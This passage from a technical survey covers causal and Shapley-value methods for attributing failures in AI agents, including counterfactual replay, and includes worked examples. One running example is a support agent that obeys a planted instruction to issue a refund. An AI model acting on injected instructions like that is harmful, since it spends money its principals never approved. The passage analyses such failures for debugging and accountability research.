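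This formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms. The shares must add up to the total (efficiency). Interchangeable components, like the note and the tool, must get equal shares (symmetry). A component that never changes the outcome must get nothing (null player). When two totals are added together, each component's shares must be added too (additivity).

| Fault | Shapley value | Responsibility, both sources consulted | Responsibility, tool as backup | If somebody repairs only this |
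|---|---|---|---|---|
| *L*, no cross-check | 5/12 | 1 | 1 | no refund |
| *S*, no approval step | 5/12 | 1 | 1 | no refund |
| *M*, stale note | 1/12 | 1/2 | 1/2 | refund goes out |
| *T*, faulty tool | 1/12 | 1/2 | 0 | refund goes out |

If the refund cost the shop $1,200, the Shapley values would assign $500 each to *L* and *S* and $100 each to *M* and *T*. These shares are a poor guide to repairs. Adding the cross-check, whose share is five twelfths, prevents the whole loss, and so does repairing the note and the tool together, whose shares total one sixth.

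The Shapley column applies to both versions of the agent. In the backup version, the scaffold calls the tool only if the note is missing from memory. The refund requires only *L* and *S* if the note is present, and also requires *T* if it is absent. This is the same condition as before, *L* and *S* and (*M* or *T*), so all 16 combinations have the same outcomes and the tool's Shapley value is still 1/12, even though the tool never ran. Any other rule that uses only these 16 numbers would also give the same result for both agents.

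An analyst can separate them by fixing the scaffold's decision not to call the tool at its actual value. The refund then depends only on *L*, *S* and *M*, which get 1/3 each, and the tool gets 0. But this step again uses the witness from the Halpern–Pearl definition.

### One agent in 32 versions

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested every combination of five scaffold parts, each a block of a few hundred characters in the prompt. The planning block instructs the model to plan before each action, the memory block (an instruction, not a memory store) to keep track of confirmed facts, the reasoning block to set out evidence and gaps, and the reflection block to assess after each result whether it helped. The tool-use block describes commands for searching, looking up a keyword and submitting an answer.

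The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 100 questions each from the benchmarks HotpotQA and GSM8K. HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, and Liu scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the correct one. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, scored by the fraction answered correctly. Liu scored all 32 combinations on each benchmark, so computing the Shapley values did not require sampling combinations.

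| Part | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Apart from rounding, the HotpotQA values add up to the difference between the scores of the agent with all five parts (0.210) and the agent with none (0.047). Liu acknowledges that the value for tool use is partly an artefact, because an agent without that part has no command for submitting an answer. On GSM8K the values add up to 0.240, which is the full agent's accuracy, so the agent with no parts must have scored zero.

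A negative Shapley value means that a part lowered the score on average. In Liu's published scores, adding planning lowered the HotpotQA score for 15 of the 16 combinations of the other four parts. Reflection had a value near zero, and its effect was much less consistent. It lowered the score by 0.072 when added to tool use alone and raised it by 0.107 when added to planning, tool use and reasoning.

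The full agent, with all five parts, did worse than several smaller ones. On HotpotQA, the agent with only tool use scored 0.284 and the full agent scored 0.210. When Liu repeated this comparison with ten random seeds, the averages were 0.233 and 0.177 (*p* = 0.023). On GSM8K, an agent with tool use, reasoning and reflection solved 43% of the problems and the full agent solved 24%. *AEL* (2026) similarly reports that, for an agent that learns over 208 episodes, every mechanism added to the best configuration lowered performance.

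Extra parts seem to hurt stronger models less. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the best subset scored 0.441 and the full agent 0.372, but the difference came from a single run and was not significant. With Claude Haiku 4.5, tool use alone scored 0.396 and the full agent 0.398. There is little reason to assume that a planning prompt would harm the much stronger agents of late 2026.

The Shapley values are exact only in the sense that Liu tested every combination, because the scores themselves are noisy. The agent with every part except memory came third in the full sweep, at 0.254, but averaged 0.170 over ten seeds, the lowest of the eleven averages Liu lists. The Shapley values for HotpotQA come from that single sweep.

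The Shapley values also measure a part's average usefulness over many questions, not its role in any one failure. By additivity, each HotpotQA value is the average of 100 values, one per question, and these can differ in sign. Liu looked at 19 questions that the agent with tool use alone answered well and the full agent failed. Reflection disrupted 68% of them, although its average value was slightly positive (+0.004). On 13 of the 19, at least one part was safe to add while another was not. A developer could use reflection's average to help decide whether to include it for this model and this kind of question, but would learn almost nothing from it about any one of those 19 failures.

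### Absent, replaced or repaired

Switching a fault off in the refund example means repairing it, whereas switching a part off in Liu's experiment means removing it, which often has a different effect. Removing the refund agent's memory store would delete the stale note along with every correct one. Removing its language model would count as a perfect repair, because an agent without a model never pays a refund.

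*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of agents and treats the choice of reference state as part of the definition. The reference state is what replaces an agent when the analyst intervenes. It can be nothing, the same role with a different language model, or the same agent with an improved prompt. Each choice produces its own set of Shapley values.

The experiments used teams of GPT-5.4 agents on PlanCraft, a set of planning tasks based on Minecraft. An index measured how evenly importance was spread over the team, reaching 1 when all agents mattered equally. In teams led by an orchestrator, removing agents gave an index of 0.58, while replacing their models gave 0.93. This makes sense because a team may not run at all without its orchestrator, but it still runs with a different model in that role.

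Two studies' Shapley values for "planning" can measure different things. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) gives values for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. According to Lu and colleagues, it swaps the model behind each module instead of removing the module, so its planning value cannot confirm or contradict Liu's.

For a failure investigation, the most useful reference state is usually the component working as specified. That is easy to define for date arithmetic and much harder for a language model's judgement. The other components also matter because, as Jarmak notes, the result of removing a part holds only for the configuration it was removed from.

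Changing the measured outcome can also reverse a ranking. When Lu and colleagues audited a team of medical agents, some agents that improved diagnostic accuracy lowered the team's score for ethical behaviour, so the same agent could deserve credit for one outcome and blame for the other.

### Which methods run the agent again

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) computes Shapley values for an agent's tools by rerunning the agent with different subsets of them. It scores each subset by how similar the agent's answer is to the one it gives with all its tools, as measured by a text-embedding model. The score doesn't measure whether the answer is correct. If the answer with all tools is wrong, a high Shapley value shows that a tool influenced that answer, but not whether the tool malfunctioned or the model misread a good result.

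In tests with GPT-4o-mini, the expected tool had an average score of 0.53, and deliberately irrelevant tools averaged 0.07. The expected tool scored highest for six of seven prompts. Horovicz also reports that removing the highest-scoring tool changed answers far more than removing the lowest-scoring one. This is nearly circular, because the scores already include the effect of removing each tool, measured by the same kind of similarity.

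Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, assign blame to whole agents. They build a graph of which agent's output fed which other agent, then multiply each agent's Shapley value by a simulated estimate of how much the outcome would have improved if that agent had performed normally. As Shah points out, the method works on static logs, so it doesn't require rerunning the agents.

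On Who&When, a set of labelled failures published by Zhang and colleagues, the method picked the right agent in 48.5% of the automatically generated cases, while a language model that just read the whole transcript did so in 54.3%. The method did slightly better on the hand-built systems, by 56.8% to 55.2%, and was clearly better at finding the responsible step. Leaving out the Shapley values reduced its agent accuracy by 6.4 points and its step accuracy by 11.7, so they seem to help.

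The method reverses the direction of data flow to get the direction of causation, which is puzzling. In Ma and colleagues' example, an upstream agent passes bad data to a downstream agent, which then fails. Data and causation run the same way there, so the example doesn't justify the reversal, even though omitting it lowered accuracy.

They did rerun agents to test repairs. For 50 failed runs, a language model rewrote the step identified as the cause, and the agents continued from there. The success rate rose from 15.4% to 37.8%, compared with 18.3% after random repairs. This supports the usefulness of the diagnoses better than their agreement with human labels does, although it tests the complete method and not the Shapley values alone.

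Asking a language model to predict the result of a rerun takes less compute than running it, but the predictions are unreliable. Lu and colleagues compared such predictions with the results of real removals on PlanCraft, and the two disagreed in 30–52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the team failed. More capable models were not consistently more accurate.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) presents another method that works from a single recorded run. A language model traces each scored part of the final answer back to the messages that supported it. The method then finds the smallest groups of agents that would have been enough to support the answer, and divides the score among them with the Shapley formula. Jiang and colleagues prove that the results equal ordinary Shapley values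 if, among other conditions, the order of the steps doesn't matter and no agent's contribution masks another's.

This approach would handle the backup refund agent well, because a tool that never ran has no messages to trace. It would have trouble with the missing approval step, because an omitted safeguard also leaves no messages.

### The cost of testing every combination

Testing every combination is practical only when there are few components. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) could test all eight combinations of three tools, and Liu's 32 combinations were still manageable. Horovicz tests about half of all combinations, or roughly 130 for eight tools. At the same rate, 20 tools would require testing more than 500,000 combinations.

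The usual alternative is permutation sampling. The analyst draws a random order, switches the components on one by one, records how much each changes the outcome, and averages over many orders. The computation required then depends on the number of orders drawn, but estimating rare effects accurately takes many orders. With 100 random orders for the refund, the estimate for the stale note has a standard error of about 0.028, a third of the true value of 0.083.

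Shah applies the method to the steps of a run and pairs every random order with its reverse. A step that comes early in one order comes late in the other, which tends to cancel some of the sampling error. His tool also measures a combination again each time it comes up, because reusing one noisy measurement would make the results look more certain than they are.

Assuming results for untested combinations can be worse than leaving those combinations out. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner*, use Shapley values to score rules that an agent retrieves from memory. They rerun the model with different subsets of rules and count any untested subset as a failure. If the agent succeeded with a subset that lacked a rule, and nobody tested that subset with the rule added, the comparison makes the rule look harmful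 without evidence.

Leave-one-out, which removes one component at a time from the full agent, takes the least compute. Lu and colleagues found that it identified the most important agents about as well as methods that test many combinations, with between a half and a twelfth of the compute. But it fails when components duplicate each other. The last column of the first table shows this for the refund, where removing either the note or the tool alone makes no difference.

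### Orders that follow the causes

Asymmetric Shapley values can give different orders different weights, and ordinary Shapley values are the special case in which all the weights are equal, as *Beyond Shapley* (2026) notes. For root-cause analysis, the idea is to keep only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If an early fault and its later symptom carry the same information, the early fault then gets all the credit.

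Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, show how asymmetric Shapley values can go wrong. If the outcome is the product of two independent variables, each centred on zero, knowing the first doesn't help to predict the outcome until the second is known too. A method meant to favour root causes therefore gives all the credit to the second variable, although both contributed equally.

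Agent failures often need several faults at once, so the warning applies to them. The four refund faults don't cause one another, but suppose an auditor orders them by when they act: the two inputs, then the cross-check, then the approval step. If the auditor adds the faults in this order, the refund goes out only when the approval step is missing, so *S* gets all the blame. If the auditor starts with all four faults and repairs them in the same order, the refund stops once both inputs are right, so the note and the tool each get half the blame and *S* gets none. Ordinary Shapley values are the same whether the auditor adds faults or repairs them.

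Kelen and colleagues prove that asymmetric values behave better for additive models, in which each variable has a separate effect. A failure that requires two faults together is not additive. *cc-Shapley* (2026) adds simple cases in which asymmetric values behave inconsistently when one variable affects another through a third. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), which attributes a financial agent's losses to decisions and infrastructure faults, cites Kelen and colleagues' warning.

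### Rules for dividing blame among several agents

Researchers were comparing ways to divide blame before language-model agents existed. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) begins with 100 fishermen who share a lake. If ten or more overfish, the fish die out. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he overfishes too, and none could have saved the fish alone. Judged individually, each has almost no blame, though together they clearly caused the loss.

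Friedenberg and Halpern first assign blame to groups. A group's blame depends on how much it could have reduced the chance of the bad outcome by coordinating, with a discount if coordination would have been burdensome. Shapley values then divide the whole group's blame among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern rely on H. Peyton Young's 1985 theorem that no other rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity means that if someone contributes at least as much to every group's blame in one situation as in a second, they get at least as much blame in the first.

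Nobody's share can be negative under this scheme, because a larger group can always do whatever a smaller group within it could have done. Scaffold parts can have negative values, because adding an instruction to a prompt can make the whole agent worse. This is how planning got a negative value in Liu's study.

A person's share can rise while the total falls. In one example, a committee rejects a bill that its members could have used social pressure to get each other to pass. A member who believes such pressure works well has a share of 0.073 out of a total of 0.390. If she believes it works less well, the total drops to 0.317 but her share rises to 0.079, because her vote matters more when the alternatives are weak.

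Some philosophers would not divide the total. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and not in fixed amounts from each. Cooper would presumably reject the efficiency axiom. The refund gives his view some support, since "the note contributed one twelfth" doesn't describe anything that happened in the run.

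Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, call a blame attribution rule performance-monotonic if an agent never gets more blame for switching to behaviour that works at least as well, given what the others are doing. They prove that no rule can have this property along with efficiency, symmetry and zero blame for agents who never make a difference. Shapley values have the other three properties, so they sometimes give an agent more blame for such a switch.

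A constructed example shows how. A model writes answers and a separate component checks them, with these success rates:

| | Lenient checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 50% | 60% |
| Best possible model | 100% | 70% |

With the current model, switching to the strict checker raises the success rate by ten points, yet the checker's Shapley blame rises from 5 points to 15. The blame is the average of two quantities. The first, how much a better checker could add with the current model, falls from 10 points to 0. The second, the shortfall that would remain with the best possible model, rises from 0 points to 30. The strict checker therefore gets more blame because it would not suit a better model, even though it suits the one the company has.

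The simplest performance-monotonic rule blames each agent for the improvement it could have made alone. For the refund, this gives 1 each to *L* and *S*, which adds up to twice the total blame, and nothing to the note or the tool, though both were faulty. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation. For every possible group, it divides the improvement the group could have made equally among the members that matter in at least one combination. In the refund case, it gives 1/4 each to *L* and *S* and 11/60 each to *M* and *T*, and leaves 2/15 of the blame unassigned. It never assigns more than the total, but it is performance-monotonic only when the switch doesn't change which agents matter.

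These results concern average performance, not single events, as *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* points out. They still matter to companies that jointly supply an agent and agree to share its losses. If their contract divides every loss completely, treats equal contributions equally and charges nothing to a supplier whose component never matters, a supplier will in some situations pay more because it improved its component.

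## Counterfactual replay of a four-step decision

The refund example had equations, and Liu's experiment had scores for every combination of parts. Someone investigating a failed run usually has neither. Counterfactual replay reruns the agent with a change to get the missing results.

### Five ways to change a run

Shah's open-source tool, Causal Agent Replay, describes each step by the state the model decided from (its instructions, tool descriptions and message history), the action it chose and the result that came back. The user supplies a function that scores the outcome between 0 and 1. An investigator can then do one of five things at a step:

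- resample the action, so that the same model chooses again from the same state
- force a particular action
- replace the result that a tool returned
- edit the message history
- swap in a different model from that step on

After any of these changes, the model makes all its later decisions again. The tool runs the agent forward many times and reports the change in the failure rate with a confidence interval.

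With the last three options, an engineer can test a tool, a memory store or the model as a whole. In the refund case, the engineer could replace the lookup tool's "eligible" with the right answer, or delete the stale note from the prompt. Neither change alone would stop the refund, so a replay that changes one thing at a time has the same trouble with overdetermination as the but-for test.

Resampling and substitution can give very different results for the same decision. Suppose a model issues a wrongful refund in 95 of 100 attempts from the same prompt. Resampling the decision lowers the failure rate by only five points, while substituting a refusal could prevent the failure every time. The resampling effect is small because the model nearly always makes the same bad decision from that prompt, so a small effect doesn't show that the model is blameless.

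### The last step that could have saved the run

To find the step responsible, Shah resamples each step in turn while keeping the earlier steps fixed, but this also resamples every later step. In the support agent that obeyed a planted instruction to issue a refund, resampling the harmless order lookup also resamples the refund decision, which may come out differently. The lookup then appears to affect the outcome, and the size of its effect doesn't show that this impression is wrong.

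Shah's solution is the point-of-commitment rule, which attributes the failure to the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero. Having the agent choose again at a later step does not prevent the failure. For the support agent, the rule selects the decision to refund rather than the payment, because a model that has decided on a refund will almost always pay it.

Shah tested the tool on artificial models with known answers. In one three-step model, the middle step determined the outcome, and the rule identified it. In another, the run failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The tool estimated Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about 0 for the third. The exact values sum to 0.91.

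That total implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing one step while the other keeps its bad choice lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0.3, a difference of 0.70. Redrawing it when the other is also redrawn lowers the rate from 0.3 to 0.09, a difference of 0.21. Each step's Shapley value is the average of these two differences, 0.455.

Resampling one step at a time counts some of the effect twice. Resampling the earlier step also redraws the later one, and this lowers the failure rate by 0.91. Resampling the later step lowers it by 0.70. The two reductions add up to 1.61, more than the total effect of 0.91.

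### Corrected actions

*CausalFlow* uses substitution, with *K* = 3 proposed corrections for each step. The step's score is

1 if at least one of the three corrections turns failure into success, and 0 otherwise.

A step gets the same score whether only one of its three corrections prevents the failure or all three do. If a failure needs two mistakes, both can score 1. If either mistake alone would have caused the failure, both score 0.

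The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs on four benchmarks, but 354 of these repairs are predictions. The researchers executed the corrected code against its tests only on MBPP, a set of Python exercises. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and for two sets of research questions, SealQA Hard and MedBrowseComp, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded. One appendix lists GSM8K among the executed benchmarks, but the set-up and cost sections both describe prediction.

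The researchers audited 30 repairs from each of the two research benchmarks and accepted 91% and 86% of those they could judge. These rates are reassuring about the grading, but they don't establish that the agent would have reached those answers. Nobody reran it, and Lu and colleagues found such predictions unreliable.

The language model that writes the corrections receives the correct final answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the success rate of its proposals fell from 63% to 41% on SealQA Hard and from 65% to 59% on MedBrowseComp. It rose by six points on MBPP and hardly changed on GSM8K. *CausalFlow* explains that the answer helps by narrowing a large search. But the success rate would also drop if the model had been putting the answer into its corrections, and the success of such a correction would be little evidence about the step it replaced.

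*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses corrected actions, to label failures for training a smaller diagnostic model. Its analyzer, the language model DeepSeek-R1, sees the failed run, any error messages and the true solution. Starting with the first step, it proposes a small correction, and the agents continue from there. The earliest step whose correction leads to success is labelled as the cause. To produce more examples, AgenTracer also corrupts steps in successful runs and labels the corrupted step as the cause if the rerun fails. The two procedures yielded more than 2,000 labelled runs.

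Both methods credit the correction with any success that follows it, but an agent that chooses again may also recover by luck. If it has a 20% chance of recovering from some point without help, there is a 49% chance that at least one of three attempts will succeed. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) adjusts for this by subtracting the success rate of placebo replays, which keep the agent's original action.

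### Two steps that matter and two that don't

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, built a four-step artificial agent on which the exact effect of every step can be worked out by hand. Each step chooses 0 or 1:

*a*₀ = 0 or 1, with equal probability

*a*₁ = 0 or 1, with equal probability (the retrieval)

*a*₂ = 0 or 1, with equal probability

*a*₃ = *a*₁ if *u* < *q*, and 1 − *a*₁ otherwise (the tool call)

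*y* = *w* *a*₁ + (1 − *w*) *a*₃

Here *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. Mahale mostly uses *q* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.5, so the tool call follows the retrieval nine times in ten, and the two count equally towards the outcome. Steps 0 and 2 are inert, meaning they influence nothing. If 1 stands for a bad choice, *y* is the severity of the failure.

In the run that Mahale analyzes, the four choices are 0, 1, 1 and 1, with *u* = 0.77, so *y* is 1. The table gives the average change in *y* when each step is resampled. In the second column, later steps make new choices, as in Shah's method.

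| Step | Fresh randomness | Common random numbers | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, inert | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2, inert | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

With fresh randomness, resampling the inert step 0 has exactly the same effect as resampling the retrieval. Mahale proves that this holds in every run of the chain. After step 0 is resampled, the retrieval is drawn again and equals 1 half the time. The tool call is then 1 with probability ½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½. So *y* averages ½*w* + ½(1 − *w*) = ½, and the effect is ½ minus the real *y*. Resampling the retrieval directly starts the same chain of draws, so its effect is the same.

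Steps 2 and 3 have the same measured effect for a similar reason. Resampling either one keeps the retrieval fixed and redraws the tool call. No effect-size threshold can therefore separate the inert steps from the active ones.

Methods based on corrected actions would have the same problem if they resampled the later steps. Suppose failure means *y* > 0 and an analyzer edits step 0, which is inert. The retrieval and the tool call are both 0 with probability 0.5 × 0.9, so the run recovers 45% of the time. AgenTracer's search for the earliest successful correction would then identify step 0 as the cause in 45% of such runs. With three attempts, *CausalFlow*'s score for step 0 would be 1 in 83% of them.

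### Using the same luck twice

Common random numbers remove this confusion. The altered run uses the same random draws as the real one, so only the resampled step and its consequences can differ. In the chain, *u* stays at 0.77, so resampling step 0 changes nothing else and has an effect of exactly zero. Resampling the retrieval still has an effect of −0.50, because the tool call copies the retrieval's output. In structural causal model terms, the context of the run stays fixed.

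However, an exact zero doesn't prove that a step did nothing. When *u* is 0.9 or more, the tool call takes the opposite value to the retrieval, so one is 1 and the other is 0. This makes *y* equal to ½ whichever value the retrieval takes, so the retrieval's effect is exactly zero. This happened in 9.7% of 20,000 simulated runs. The effect with fresh randomness is also zero in these runs (½ − ½), and more reruns would not help.

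The two paths cancel exactly only when they have equal weight. Mahale tried five other values of *w* and found no exact zeros. The paths in a real agent will rarely have equal weight, but two opposing paths can still make an important step look minor.

Mahale also compared Shah's point-of-commitment rule with choosing the step that has the largest effect under common random numbers. In 60 simulated runs, Shah's rule selected the tool call every time, but the retrieval had the largest effect in 52. In the other eight, the retrieval's effect probably cancelled out, leaving the tool call as the only step with any effect.

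The two rules identify different things, so Mahale doesn't conclude that either is wrong. Shah's rule identifies the last point at which choosing again could still have improved the outcome, which helps in deciding where to put a final check. The largest effect shows whose choice made the most difference. For a developer with time to repair only one step, the retrieval looks like the better target, because resampling it lowers the severity ten times as much.

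The disagreement depends on the tool call's one-in-ten chance of doing the opposite of the retrieval. If the tool call always copied the retrieval, resampling it would change nothing, and Shah's rule would also pick the retrieval. The rule did not pick the payment in the support agent for the same reason.

Using too few reruns can also lead an investigator to blame a step that has no effect. With ten reruns, there is a 35% chance that the tool call comes out the same every time. Under the rule, the investigator must then move back to step 2, which is inert. Rerunning from step 2 also redraws the tool call, so step 2 may appear to have an effect.

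### Direct effects and the Halpern–Pearl test

A step can affect the outcome directly and by changing what later steps do. To measure the direct effect, Mahale resamples the step and keeps all later steps as they were in the original run. With the tool call held at 1, resampling the retrieval gives an average *y* of 0.75, so its direct effect is −0.25. Subtracting this from the total effect under common random numbers leaves a mediated effect of −0.25.

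In the runs where the total effect is zero, the direct effect still has a magnitude of 0.25. However, measuring the direct effect can require unlikely combinations, such as a retrieval of 0 followed by a tool call of 1, which would happen only one time in ten. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how plausible the held choices are, and treating the split between direct and mediated effects as approximate when those choices are unlikely.

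Reporting the mediated effect as a percentage of the total fails when the direct and mediated effects have opposite signs. Mahale's example is a retrieval that supports approving an application but also leads a later check to raise a flag. In a version of the chain with the tool call's sign reversed and *w* = 0.2, the direct effect is −0.10 and the mediated effect is +0.40, so the mediated "share" of the +0.30 total is 133%. Mahale had preregistered a ranking based on this share before noticing the problem, which statisticians had described in the 1990s.

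A witness in Halpern's definition also holds later steps at their real values, so we can apply that definition to the same chain, with *u* as part of the context. The table gives each step's status and degree of responsibility.

| Retrieval, tool call | *y* | Failure means | Retrieval | Tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | *y* > 0 | cause, 1 | not a cause |
| 1, 1 | 1 | *y* = 1 | cause, 1 | cause, 1 |
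| 1, 0 | ½ | *y* > 0 | cause, ½ | not a cause |
| 0, 1 | ½ | *y* > 0 | not a cause | cause, 1 |

The first two rows describe Mahale's main run and differ only in the outcome check. If any positive severity counts as failure, changing the retrieval to 0 also changes the tool call to 0 and prevents the failure. Changing only the tool call leaves *y* at ½, so the run still fails and the tool call is not a cause. If only the full severity of 1 counts as failure, changing either step prevents it, so both are but-for causes.

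The last two rows are the runs where the retrieval's total effect is zero. In half of these runs, the retrieval was 1 and the tool call reversed it to 0. Changing the retrieval alone would make the tool call 1, so the run would still fail. But if we hold the tool call at its actual value of 0, changing the retrieval lowers *y* to 0. The retrieval is therefore a cause with a witness of one variable, and its degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + 1) = ½.

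In the other half, the retrieval was 0 and the tool call was 1. Here the tool call is a but-for cause and the retrieval is not a cause. The direct effect is −0.25 where the retrieval made the outcome worse and +0.25 where it made the outcome better. The total effect is zero in both cases, so it does not distinguish a harmful retrieval from a helpful one.

We can also work out Shah's Shapley method by hand on this chain, by comparing the average of *y* with different sets of steps held at their real choices. In the main run, that average is 0.5 with nothing held, 0.95 with only the retrieval held, 0.75 with only the tool call held and 1 with both held. This gives Shapley values of 0.35 for the retrieval and 0.15 for the tool call. The inert steps get exactly 0, even though every step that isn't held makes a new choice.

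In the run where the tool call reversed a bad retrieval, the Shapley values are +0.35 for the retrieval and −0.35 for the tool call. They sum to zero but still show both contributions. Using Shapley values avoids attributing false effects to the inert steps and a false zero to the retrieval, but it requires testing many more combinations.

### Steps that always come out the same

Resampling can't measure the effect of a step that never varies. With *q* = 1, the tool call always copies the retrieval, so redrawing it never changes its choice and all its measured effects are exactly zero. Mahale recommends publishing each step's change rate, which is how often resampling produced a different action. If the change rate is zero, a zero effect means that the experiment never tested a different action at that step.

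This limitation affects most parts of the agent other than the model. The date bug in the refund agent's lookup tool produces the same wrong answer on every call, and a stale note doesn't change between runs either. An investigator who only resampled would find no effect for either one, and might blame whichever model decision happened to vary. Substitution works on such steps. The Halpern–Pearl test does too, because it can set the tool call to 0 even if the tool could never have produced that value.

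### Why a hosted model may not replay exactly

Common random numbers only work if the model gives the same output for the same prompt and the same draws. This should be easiest at a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), but the output of models on shared servers can vary even then.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City".

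The answers differed because the server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that token.

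With software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the deterministic version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that, besides batching, the number and version of the graphics processors affect a model's output, especially for reasoning models, whose long chains of thought give small early differences more time to grow. Shah found that a local model handling one request at a time replayed exactly with a fixed seed, but this isn't guaranteed. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran a single request at a time on an H100 processor and still got different outputs for the same prompt until they disabled one component of the default software.

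For agents, the variation matters most when it changes an action. Qi and colleagues found that changing the batch altered the tool call for 2 of 188 test queries, or about 1%. If every call carried the same independent risk, a run of 50 calls would have a 41% chance of at least one altered call. Their system makes a chosen request reproducible by fixing the shape of its batch, and its outputs were identical in all the reported tests. However, it requires the same hardware, software and batch size each time, and an outsider replaying a run through a company's public service can't control these.

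Even if the model is perfectly reproducible, its prompts in the altered run soon differ from those in the original. In an experiment with a web-browsing agent, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures* (2026) removed the agent's chosen action from its list of options and ran the agent again. One step later, the original and altered runs chose the same action in only 28.1% of cases.

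Different prompts give the next token different probabilities, so the same random number can select a different token. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in the real run and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in the altered one. A standard sampler divides the range from 0 to 1 into sections of these lengths and picks the token whose section contains the random number. B occupies the section from 0.4 to 0.7 in the real run and from 0.2 to 0.5 in the altered run, although its probability is the same. The two runs pick the same token only 60% of the time, although the maximum possible is 80%.

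Mahale recommends maximal coupling, which always achieves the highest possible agreement. For distributions about as far apart as those in the example, it produced agreement 82% of the time, whatever the vocabulary size. Sharing the random number produced agreement 41% of the time in one test with 32 tokens, and as little as 0.4% of the time with 100,000, close to the vocabulary size of a real model. Maximal coupling needs the real run's random draws and also its token probabilities, which somebody must record or recompute with an extra pass through the model. Mahale tested it on artificial distributions, not on a language model.

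Exact replay often isn't possible, so both researchers measure how far replays fall short of it. Shah reports how often a replay with nothing changed reproduces the original actions. Mahale adds that nobody should report an effect smaller than the difference that unchanged replays produce.

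## A dropped payment message and other causes outside the agent

Replaying an agent's decisions can only uncover causes among those decisions. *CausalLoss-Fin*, published in September 2026, describes a simulated case with causes elsewhere. A shop's payment agent was handling a $24.99 order whose payment seemed stuck. The payment went through, but the message reporting this never reached the payment processor's records. The agent kept checking those records, saw no settled payment and handed the case to a human analyst. The shop ended up $28.00 worse off than if the agent had known about the payment.

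### One order and seven faults

The case takes place in the simulated payment world of *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026). A payment processor, a ledger, an order system and a bank feed each receive a separate stream of messages about a payment. A fault generator delays, duplicates, drops and reorders these messages, so the four systems' records can differ for minutes at a time. The agent can read any of the systems, wait, retry the payment, ship the goods, refund the customer or pay $18 to escalate the case. Goods cost the shop 60% of the order value, so the $28.00 matches the lost margin of about $10 plus the escalation fee.

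The agent is a hand-written loop that alternates between reading and deciding, without a language model. Because the agent is deterministic and the fault schedule is fixed, *CausalLoss-Fin* can restore one message, rerun the case and attribute any difference in the outcome to that message. The run contained seven faults. Restoring the dropped settlement message removed the whole loss, and so did undoing a reordering at the bank feed. Neither fault would have caused the loss without the other. The Shapley value is $14.00 for each of these two faults and zero for the other five.

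A method that can alter only the agent's steps instead attributes the full $28.00 loss to the decision not to ship at the first step. It tries other decisions at each step, and shipping at the first would have avoided the loss. But the agent had no evidence at that point that the money had arrived.

Shipping without such evidence would also be a bad rule. *FinalityBench* includes 45 pairs of orders that look identical when the agent must decide, although one payment will settle and the other will fail. A policy that ships at the first sign of payment loses an average of $113.07 on the orders whose payments settle and $393.99 on those whose payments fail. With hindsight, an investigator would recommend shipping one order in each pair and holding the other, but no agent could have known which to ship.

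### When the causal model has no variable for the cause

Halpern (2014) points out in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that we can't conclude that smoking caused Sam's lung cancer if our causal model has no variable for smoking. Likewise, if the only variables are the agent's steps, we can identify only a step as the cause, even when a lost message caused the failure.

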